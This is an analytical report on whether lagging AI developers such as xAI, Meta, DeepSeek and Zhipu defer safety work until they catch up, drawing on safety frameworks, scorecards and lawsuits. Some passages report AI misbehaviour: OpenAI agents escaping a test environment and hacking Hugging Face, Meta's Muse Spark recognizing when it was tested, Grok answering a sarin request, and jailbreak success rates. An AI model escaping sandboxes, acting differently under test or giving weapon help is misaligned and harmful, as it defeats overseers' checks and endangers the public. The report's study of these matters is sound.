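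Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, denied that the company had skipped testing Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless". OpenAI and Google had also published some reports late, though most leading companies had released at least some safety information about their strongest models.

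Users soon found problems that more testing might have caught. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. In it, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so preventing misuse depended on the safeguards around the model. But ailabwatch found no meaningful safeguards at launch, and about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for a way to make the nerve agent sarin. xAI then blocked such requests. For roughly seven weeks, the public could apparently use a model that its own maker thought needed protections it did not have.

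The first version of the card also described tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, and that other leading models posed a similar risk. xAI removed this passage within two days without announcing the change, and it is still unclear why. The finding gives some support to the marginal danger argument for deferral, but only if the safeguards on the other models were equally weak.

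### Three versions of the framework

xAI has published three frameworks since the draft. The August 2025 version contained two numerical limits. Before releasing a model, xAI had to show that it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to mislead.

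ailabwatch objected that MASK measures whether a model will lie when someone asks it to, which reveals little about whether it has harmful aims of its own. The draft had also included example limits for tests of dangerous abilities, which xAI dropped. Grok 4's results on hacking tests were well above the draft's figures. However, the draft did not make clear whether its limits applied before or after xAI added safeguards.

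xAI published the next version of its safety framework on December 30, 2025, two days before a California law began to require large AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it. xAI (2025) stated that the new version complied with that law and adopted the state's definition of a catastrophic risk. The third version took effect on June 30, 2026, about a month before the European Union could begin fining developers under its own rules. It took much of its terminology from the EU's code of practice for AI models (xAI, 2026).

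| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The same | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The same | No number |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | The same | No number |
| Use of models inside xAI | Not covered | Review before extensive use | Risks must be acceptable before use |
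| Release to the public | Two numerical limits | The same, but benefits may outweigh a bad test result | Risks must be acceptable in xAI's judgment |
| Theft of model weights | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker | The same | A written goal that also covers insiders and state-backed attackers |

Some of these changes made the policy firmer. In December, xAI added a review of catastrophic risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company. In June, it promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and made an acceptable result a condition of release. To prevent hacking, the December framework relied on training models to refuse harmful requests, because outside testers had found Grok less skilled than a professional hacker. By June, xAI accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring.

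Other changes made the policy weaker or harder to check. In August and December, xAI said it planned to add more numerical limits, but the June version has none. In December, xAI named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but in June it said only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" to measure a model's potential to help make weapons. The new security goal covers stronger attackers, but xAI doesn't claim to have met it. In December, xAI had claimed that its security could already stop a motivated non-state attacker, though ailabwatch found the same claim implausible when xAI made it in August.

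Numerical limits in a safety policy matter because outsiders can use them to catch violations. Soon after xAI published the August framework, it released its programming model Grok Code Fast 1. The Information reported, based on the company's own documents, that the release broke the new policy. AI Lab Watch had noticed the violation first. Under the June framework, xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable, so an outsider would find it much harder to show a violation. But a careful judgment could also be stricter than the old limits, which allowed a model to pass even if it lied on 49% of the MASK questions.

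xAI kept to the legal timetable much better than to its own. It missed the deadline it had set itself for updating the draft, but published the next two versions before the legal dates. It also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for its successor, Grok 4.6, on the same day that Grok 4.6 went on sale in the EU.

### The sexualized images

While xAI was finishing its December framework, X users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations.

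xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. Several days later, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that rates products for families, gave Grok an overall risk rating of "Unacceptable" on January 22. The reviewers criticized its age checks and content moderation.

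Neither the December framework nor the June one includes sexualized images among its main risks. Both concentrate on rarer and larger disasters, so a company could follow either closely and still have this scandal. An image tool with weak limits, connected to a large social network, was enough to cause the harm, so a leading model wasn't required.

### Devin Kim's account

In June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Complaint*, 2026). Kim was an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025 and built the tools it used to collect training data and evaluate its models. No court has ruled on his allegations.

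Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that safety had too few people and resources. In July 2025, he proposed better tests for biological risks and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor was Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led xAI's research and safety efforts until February 2026. According to Kim, Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 and said that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim alleges that Ba fired him on September 15, 2025, days before Kim was due to present to xAI's leaders on safety.

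Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored those instructions. In one alleged incident in August 2025, Ba misdescribed the model Grok Code 1 to avoid testing required by EU law, until Musk intervened. This is apparently the same model that The Information linked to a policy violation.

This part of the account is hard to reconcile with the former employee's claim to The Verge that Musk regards safety measures as censorship. Both could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but disliked limits on what Grok could say. Kim himself blames the "MechaHitler" episode on clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model, and says Musk wanted Grok to reject anything Musk considered "woke".

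If Kim is right about Musk's instructions, they had little effect on daily work at xAI because Ba, the senior manager responsible for carrying them out, did not believe in them. Ba's departure would then have removed one obstacle, although xAI had already begun to publish more about safety before he left.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A company representative had to face questions about it that autumn, when the New York City Council held hearings on AI safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify, but the council had to subpoena SpaceXAI, as Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported. The company still missed the first hearing and appeared on October 16.

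Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The number comes from one former employee in a dispute with the company, and it may leave out people who worked on testing, filters or security. ailabwatch independently wrote in 2025 that xAI had only a few safety staff. Kim left more than a year before he testified, so his figure does not show how many people do this work now.

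Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles government relations for SpaceXAI, testified that she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, afterward told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Castillo Madrid may simply have been the wrong witness, since her job does not involve training models. But sending someone who could not discuss a public lawsuit about safety did little to help the company's case.

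### What changed by Grok 4.7

xAI's safety reporting did improve after Grok 4. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, the company stated that it had evaluated the model's safety before release. It made a similar statement about Grok 4.1 in November. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included tests for harmful manipulation, nearly three months before that risk appeared in the framework. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, runs to about 40 pages and covers child safety, self-harm, weapons and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

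In September 2026, SpaceXAI announced that Grok 4.7 had "an entirely new safeguard stack" and resisted jailbreaks better than any other model the company had tested. On HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own test of risky hacking requests, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky prompts that could serve either attackers or defenders. It also scored 62.4% on LatchBio's biological safety test, which SpaceXAI called the highest score so far. These figures suggest real technical work, but SpaceXAI chose which results to announce.

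Less than a month later, Menin told the council hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself in seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026). SpaceXAI offers its image generator as a separate product, so Menin's example does not contradict the results for Grok 4.7. But it suggests the company had still not fixed the problem behind its largest scandal nine months after promising to.

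In another incident in 2026, Grok's programming tool could upload a user's entire folder to the company's servers. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, one person reported seeing it upload a password database, documents, photos and videos. SpaceXAI responded quickly, but only after customers had found the fault. It disabled the feature, Musk promised to delete the files, and the company published the tool's code.

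The new safeguards may also have had a commercial purpose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was promoting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for programming and office work than as a consumer chatbot. Businesses that let an AI model work on their code have good reason to care about security and refusals of legitimate requests, and SpaceXAI emphasized both in its announcement of Grok 4.7. It has not said that customers asked for the changes, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

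The evidence from SpaceXAI is mixed on the four tests of an entrenched practice. The company now tests models before release and publishes much more about the results. It has restricted or withdrawn features after public complaints. But there appears to be no public example of it delaying a model over a safety finding, and its safety budget and the authority of its safety staff are unknown. The reporting has continued since Ba left, which is a good sign, though the law now requires much of it.

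### Meta's two attempts to catch up

Meta began testing its AI models for safety well before they matched the best models available. Its first Llama model appeared in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. For Llama 2, released that July, Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers. Unlike xAI, Meta did not have to start from nothing, because it could draw on the large safety staff it had built for Facebook and Instagram.

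Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 models on many standard tests, about 16 months after the first GPT-4 came out. Meta studied whether the model helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and found no significant benefit over using the internet alone. Meta then published the model's weights, so anyone could remove the safeguards from their own copy.

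Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, the deadline agreed at the Seoul summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release any model that posed a high risk of catastrophe, and to stop developing any that posed a critical risk, until it had reduced the danger. But these restrictions depended partly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they were less likely to apply to a model that trailed its competitors.

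Meta then fell behind, and Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta responded by investing about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and recruiting researchers for a new AI division. In April 2026, it released the division's first major model, Muse Spark, but kept the weights private, unlike those of Llama 4. Meta described Muse Spark as competitive with leading models but acknowledged gaps in programming and long tasks.

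Meta released Muse Spark under a revised framework that also covered loss of control, and published a detailed safety report. It let Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, test a near-final version. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined, which makes its good test results less reassuring. Meta investigated and decided the finding was not a reason to delay the release.

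Among these companies, Meta offers the best evidence, with Muse Spark, of safety work growing as the capability gap closed. It wrote a broader policy, invited outside testers and stopped publishing its weights at about the time it became competitive again. Commercial motives could explain the decision on weights, since a company that has spent billions on a model may not want to give it away. Meta had also done serious testing before it caught up, so it never fully deferred safety work.

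Scandal and lawsuits, by contrast, explain Meta's safety changes to its consumer chatbots much better than catching up with competitors does. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. It later announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. By then, Meta was facing trials over harm to young people on its social networks.

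### DeepSeek, Zhipu and the Shanghai laboratory

The Chinese company DeepSeek caught up quickly on reasoning models. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming about four months after OpenAI first showed an early version of o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. The paper described some training against harmful answers but no tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons.

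Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then attacked R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and every attack succeeded. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the early version of o1 and 96% of the time against Llama 3.1, so R1 was not much worse than Meta's leading model, despite all of Meta's earlier testing.

DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a revised version of the R1 paper. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of a GPT-4o version from May 2024, and reported better results with a separate filter, which people who download the weights can leave out. The evaluation followed peer review, in which outside scientists ask for changes, so the journal may have done more to bring it about than DeepSeek's catching up with competitors did.

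Later that month, a US government testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The US government regards DeepSeek as a strategic competitor and has an interest in emphasizing its faults, but the result agrees with Cisco's. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, again with open weights, and the same center estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. By that measure, DeepSeek was further from parity than it had seemed when it released R1.

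Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the safety commitments in Seoul, but it did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve published policies includes neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek. Zhipu continued to close the capability gap. In February 2026, its GLM-5 model scored close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in programming on Zhipu's own tests, less than three months after Anthropic released that model.

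Both companies had also signed Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, promising to create safety teams and test their models. Both must also follow Chinese rules that, since 2023, have required a security assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. These rules deal largely with prohibited content, including political content, which helps explain why R1 could refuse questions about Chinese politics while complying with requests for help with crime. Because of the rules, these companies did safety work early, but mainly on the dangers the government cared about most.

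The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also develops models, began safety work before it had caught up with the leading developers. In July 2025, it worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a framework for severe risks, and tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it. It concluded that none had crossed the framework's most serious danger limits. The laboratory had less to lose by spending time on safety because it does not depend on selling a chatbot, but its work shows that a developer behind the frontier can still test for severe risks.

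### Whether parity was the trigger

Parity is hard to separate from the other possible causes, because models improved in the same years that governments passed AI laws and the public became more worried. xAI published its first full framework six weeks after it claimed to have the world's best model, which fits a plan to invest after catching up. But it had promised that framework months earlier. The "MechaHitler" episode came just before Grok 4's launch, and criticism of the model's missing report came soon after.

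The later dates are better evidence of whether xAI was waiting to catch up. xAI revised its framework just before legal deadlines in California and Europe, and restricted Grok's image tools during a scandal. Its competitive position did not change suddenly on any of those dates. Some of its largest improvements in safety reporting came in the summer of 2026, when Grok was reportedly falling behind. If xAI had been waiting to catch up, it would have had little reason to expand this work then.

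Zhipu and DeepSeek both came close to the leaders on at least some tasks, but neither had published a framework for severe risks by the end of 2025. Meta's work on Muse Spark better fits the hope that a company will invest in safety once it catches up, but Meta already had experienced safety staff and a framework to revise. None of these companies is a clear example of one that did little about safety while behind, caught up, and then invested heavily without outside pressure.

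## Scorecards comparing early and late starters in AI

xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers are too few to show whether late starters usually end up with weaker safety work. Several research groups have scored a larger number of AI companies on a common list of questions, but most of these scorecards rate what companies publish, and a company can publish a lot without changing how it works.

### The White House commitments

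In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect model weights and report what their models could and could not do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the 16 companies kept these promises.

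The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

| Signing round | Companies | Average score |
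|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

Companies that signed earlier scored higher, but the date of signing is a poor measure of when a company began its safety work. The first two rounds were only two months apart, which is too short to explain a gap of 24 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Most companies in the first group were building large general-purpose models, while the second group included Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software.

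Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and some of them hardly develop models. The commitment to protect weights covers only three of the 30 indicators, so it can account for at most 10 points of any gap. But other indicators, such as testing models for weapons risks, also fit a model developer better than a company that builds on other people's models.

Every company in the first round except Inflection belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, and none of the later signers did. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and its members got credit for sharing information about risks. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the second round, so signing early did not guarantee a high score.

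A company could also have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and Apple had just five months between signing and the cutoff. The indicator closest to an entrenched practice was whether a company gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met it, and OpenAI, the top scorer, did not.

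### Whether followers copy the leaders

If followers can copy the leaders' safety work with little effort, safety frameworks should be the easiest part to copy. Data from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, allow a rough test of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

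Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. A company that adopted the highest-scoring practices of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic.

A latecomer could have written the strongest safety framework in the industry by borrowing from everyone else's, but none did. xAI scored 16% and had the lowest score of the 12 companies for its plans to reduce the risks it had identified.

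G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and its promise of yearly outside audits was among the strongest in the study. But SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Companies far from the frontier may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to act on them soon.

The largest gap between typical and best practice was in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, compared with 75% for the best practices combined. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without new research. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

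The main drawback of copying a safety framework is probably having to follow it. Executives lose some of their power if a board committee can overrule a release. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although that is a small sum for a company of xAI's size. A follower that wants to keep its freedom therefore has a reason to leave out the rules that would be most useful to copy.

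Late starters have little to copy yet on some problems. Combined, the best practices for analyzing risk, which includes deciding how much danger is acceptable and how to measure it, score only 39%. The median score for preventing a loss of control over AI was 6%, and the leading companies mostly described research they were still doing. A company that waits for others to solve these problems could catch up before anyone has solved them.

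### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Judging whether late starters improve requires more than one set of scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four: the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Outside experts grade each company in six areas, including governance, risk assessment and the harm its products already cause. The institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

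| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | about 2.3 (C+) | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The late starters' grades have not converged on the leaders'. xAI was 0.92 points below the average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2024 and 1.67 points below by July 2026. Zhipu's gap grew from 0.56 to 1.44. Meta doubled its score but remained about one point behind, because the leaders improved by almost the same number of points. OpenAI's gain of nearly a full point shows that rapid improvement is possible on this scale, but OpenAI already had experienced safety staff.

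xAI's decline is especially relevant to deferral, because its score fell by almost half in the year after it claimed to have the world's best model. Meta, by contrast, rose to fourth place in the edition that followed Muse Spark, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework.

Part of xAI's decline may come from disclosing less. It had answered the institute's survey before but did not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. The five companies that did answer took the top five places. Careful companies may have more to report, but answering also earns credit in itself. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about four weeks before xAI's latest framework took effect and before the company published its longer model cards that summer.

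The grades are also noisy. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which is hard to explain by changes in its safety work alone. The panel and the indicators have changed between editions, and each expert chooses how to weight the indicators. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which reflects their opinions more than their practices.

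Small changes in these scores therefore mean little, but the gap between the leaders and the rest is harder to dismiss. Since July 2025, all three leaders have scored at least half a point above every other company. Even so, none of the leaders has ever scored above a C+.

### Whether the scores measure paperwork

Critics can reasonably object that all these scorecards mainly measure paperwork. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also uses news reports and some tests of AI models, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company with skilled policy writers could therefore score well even if its practices are superficial, and a careful company could score badly because it is secretive.

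The rankings also depend heavily on what researchers measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much developers disclose, the five developers that release their model weights outscored the eight that keep them private. But a developer can be open about how it built a model and still release a dangerous one. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with public weights did worst in a comparison of how AI models behave as agents.

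Testing the products avoids some of this problem. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held while xAI's and Google's did not. Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the AI Safety Index, and xAI is near the bottom, so the grades seem to reflect real differences between companies. But Google DeepMind ranks third, so a company can have a relatively good grade and a weak safeguard. Four models are too few to establish how closely the grades track product safety.

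### What the leaders did with their position

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already at the frontier that a company deferring safety hopes to reach, so their conduct is some evidence of what it might do once it catches up.

Their written commitments have weakened in important ways. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors' behavior. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

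Anthropic's old policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of the revision with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's revised framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. This is the marginal danger argument for deferral, although Google DeepMind has already caught up.

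Employees of leading AI companies defend this kind of condition by arguing that one company cannot safely slow down while the others continue. More than 1,200 of them signed a 2026 petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work that year without an international agreement.

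On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1.

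In between, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that improves a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and reported "great cost and delays" from its new security measures.

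OpenAI paused only part of its work, and smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued. It had other reasons to slow down. In July, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had called for the pause, so it may not make the same promise again.

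In August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If its closest competitor were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead in half.

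These decisions are more encouraging than the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which companies level with their rivals take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up some time despite having close competitors. But a few weeks is a small sacrifice, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to begin training in November anyway. Both companies were also expected to go public, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep moving.

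Anthropic's conduct also supports the objection about paperwork. In February it weakened its promise to pause alone, and in November it delayed its own training, so anyone judging it by its policy would have predicted wrongly. The index also covered more than that promise. The reviewers who criticized the February revision still raised Anthropic's safety framework grade to a B-, from a C+ in the previous edition, and praised the framework's detail and provisions for outside review.

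OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show safety concerns changing a company's decisions, which is one test of an entrenched practice. SpaceXAI has no comparable public example, but its models may not have reached the level of danger that OpenAI saw in Astra, in which case it would be unfair to mark the company down for not pausing.

A late starter might also miss the reason. OpenAI, by contrast, had staff to test Astra and a written threshold to compare it with, set out in a framework that dates mostly from 2023.

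## How a promise to catch up could be checked

A company that plans to invest in safety after it catches up could make a catch-up commitment, a public promise to raise its safety work to a stated level by a set date or once it meets a stated condition. Such a promise means little unless outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large, precise-sounding share of its computing power to safety research, and outsiders still cannot say for certain whether it kept its promise.

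### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not strictly promise the whole 20% to the new team.

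Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

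Even if these accounts are accurate, they don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team.

How the promise is read makes a large difference. Suppose a company had secured 100,000 chips when it made such a promise. Giving safety research 20,000 of them for four years would provide 80,000 chip-years of computing, while giving it 5,000 for four years would provide 20,000. Because the promise covered only chips secured "to date", even the larger share would be just 2% of the company's chips if it had a million by the fourth year.

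OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the pledge differently. A group of senators had asked whether OpenAI would honor it, in a letter published by the US Senate (2024). In an August 2024 post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This version no longer limited the total to computing power secured by 2023, which could make the promise larger. But it also appeared to count safety work on existing products, whereas OpenAI had originally said that the new team's research would be in addition to that work.

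### What a checkable promise needs

A promise that outsiders can check has six parts, and OpenAI's pledge was vague or silent on most of them.

| Part | OpenAI's pledge | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, since work began at once | A score or event that the company does not measure itself |
| Amount | 20% of an undisclosed total | A share of a total that an auditor can measure |
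| Date | Four years, with no yearly minimum | A minimum for every quarter |
| What counts as safety work | Work on controlling very advanced AI, by any team | A written rule for deciding which projects count |
| Checker | Nobody | A named auditor with access to records |
| Cost of failure | Bad publicity | A penalty set in advance |

The wording that sets when a promise takes effect needs particular care when a company is behind. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 White House commitments had two versions of this wording. The companies that signed in July made promises about models more powerful than any then available, so a follower could sign and have no obligations until it overtook everyone else. For those that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so a follower's next major release would count even if it trailed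 the leaders.

Wang and colleagues also recommend that a commitment specify what evidence would show a company had kept it. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they changed anything because of the promise. The White House created no system for monitoring its commitments, so researchers had to search hundreds of company documents for signs of compliance.

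Hedged wording can also make a promise impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some flexibility is reasonable while the science is unsettled, but a company that promises only to consider spending more can keep that promise without spending more.

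### Five measures and how companies can game them

An auditor could use several measures to judge whether a company's safety work has really grown. The company could manipulate each of them, though doing so would usually leave traces.

| Measure | Who can see it | How a company can game it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | The company; outsiders can estimate from job titles | Give product staff safety titles | Payroll records and private interviews |
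| Computing power | The company and its cloud providers | Relabel ordinary projects or assign slow chips | Usage logs and a random sample of projects |
| Time between testing and release | Anyone, if the company publishes both dates | Test an early version, then keep training | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models |
| Launches stopped or delayed | Mostly insiders | Describe a commercial delay as a safety decision | Launch plans given to an auditor in advance |
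| Security audits | The company and its auditor | Leave the most sensitive systems out | A published scope and surprise tests |

Staff numbers are the easiest measure to understand, but outsiders usually learn them from people who have left. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term safety had gone. Devin Kim's count of safety staff at xAI also came from a former employee. A company can also keep its total steady while replacing experienced researchers with new graduates, so an auditor should ask about departures and experience as well as headcount.

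Computing power is harder to fake because chips produce detailed usage logs, but counting only chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) can be misleading. If safety staff get 20% of a company's chip-hours on chips a quarter as fast as everyone else's, they get only about 6% of the actual computing. An auditor would need to adjust for chip speed and check that the company does not provide the hours all at once at the end of the year.

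The time between testing and release is useful only if the company tested the model it released. An auditor could check this without seeing the model's weights by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if even one weight changes. Some late changes are harmless, such as a fix for a formatting error, so the company could list its late changes and let the auditor decide which ones require new tests.

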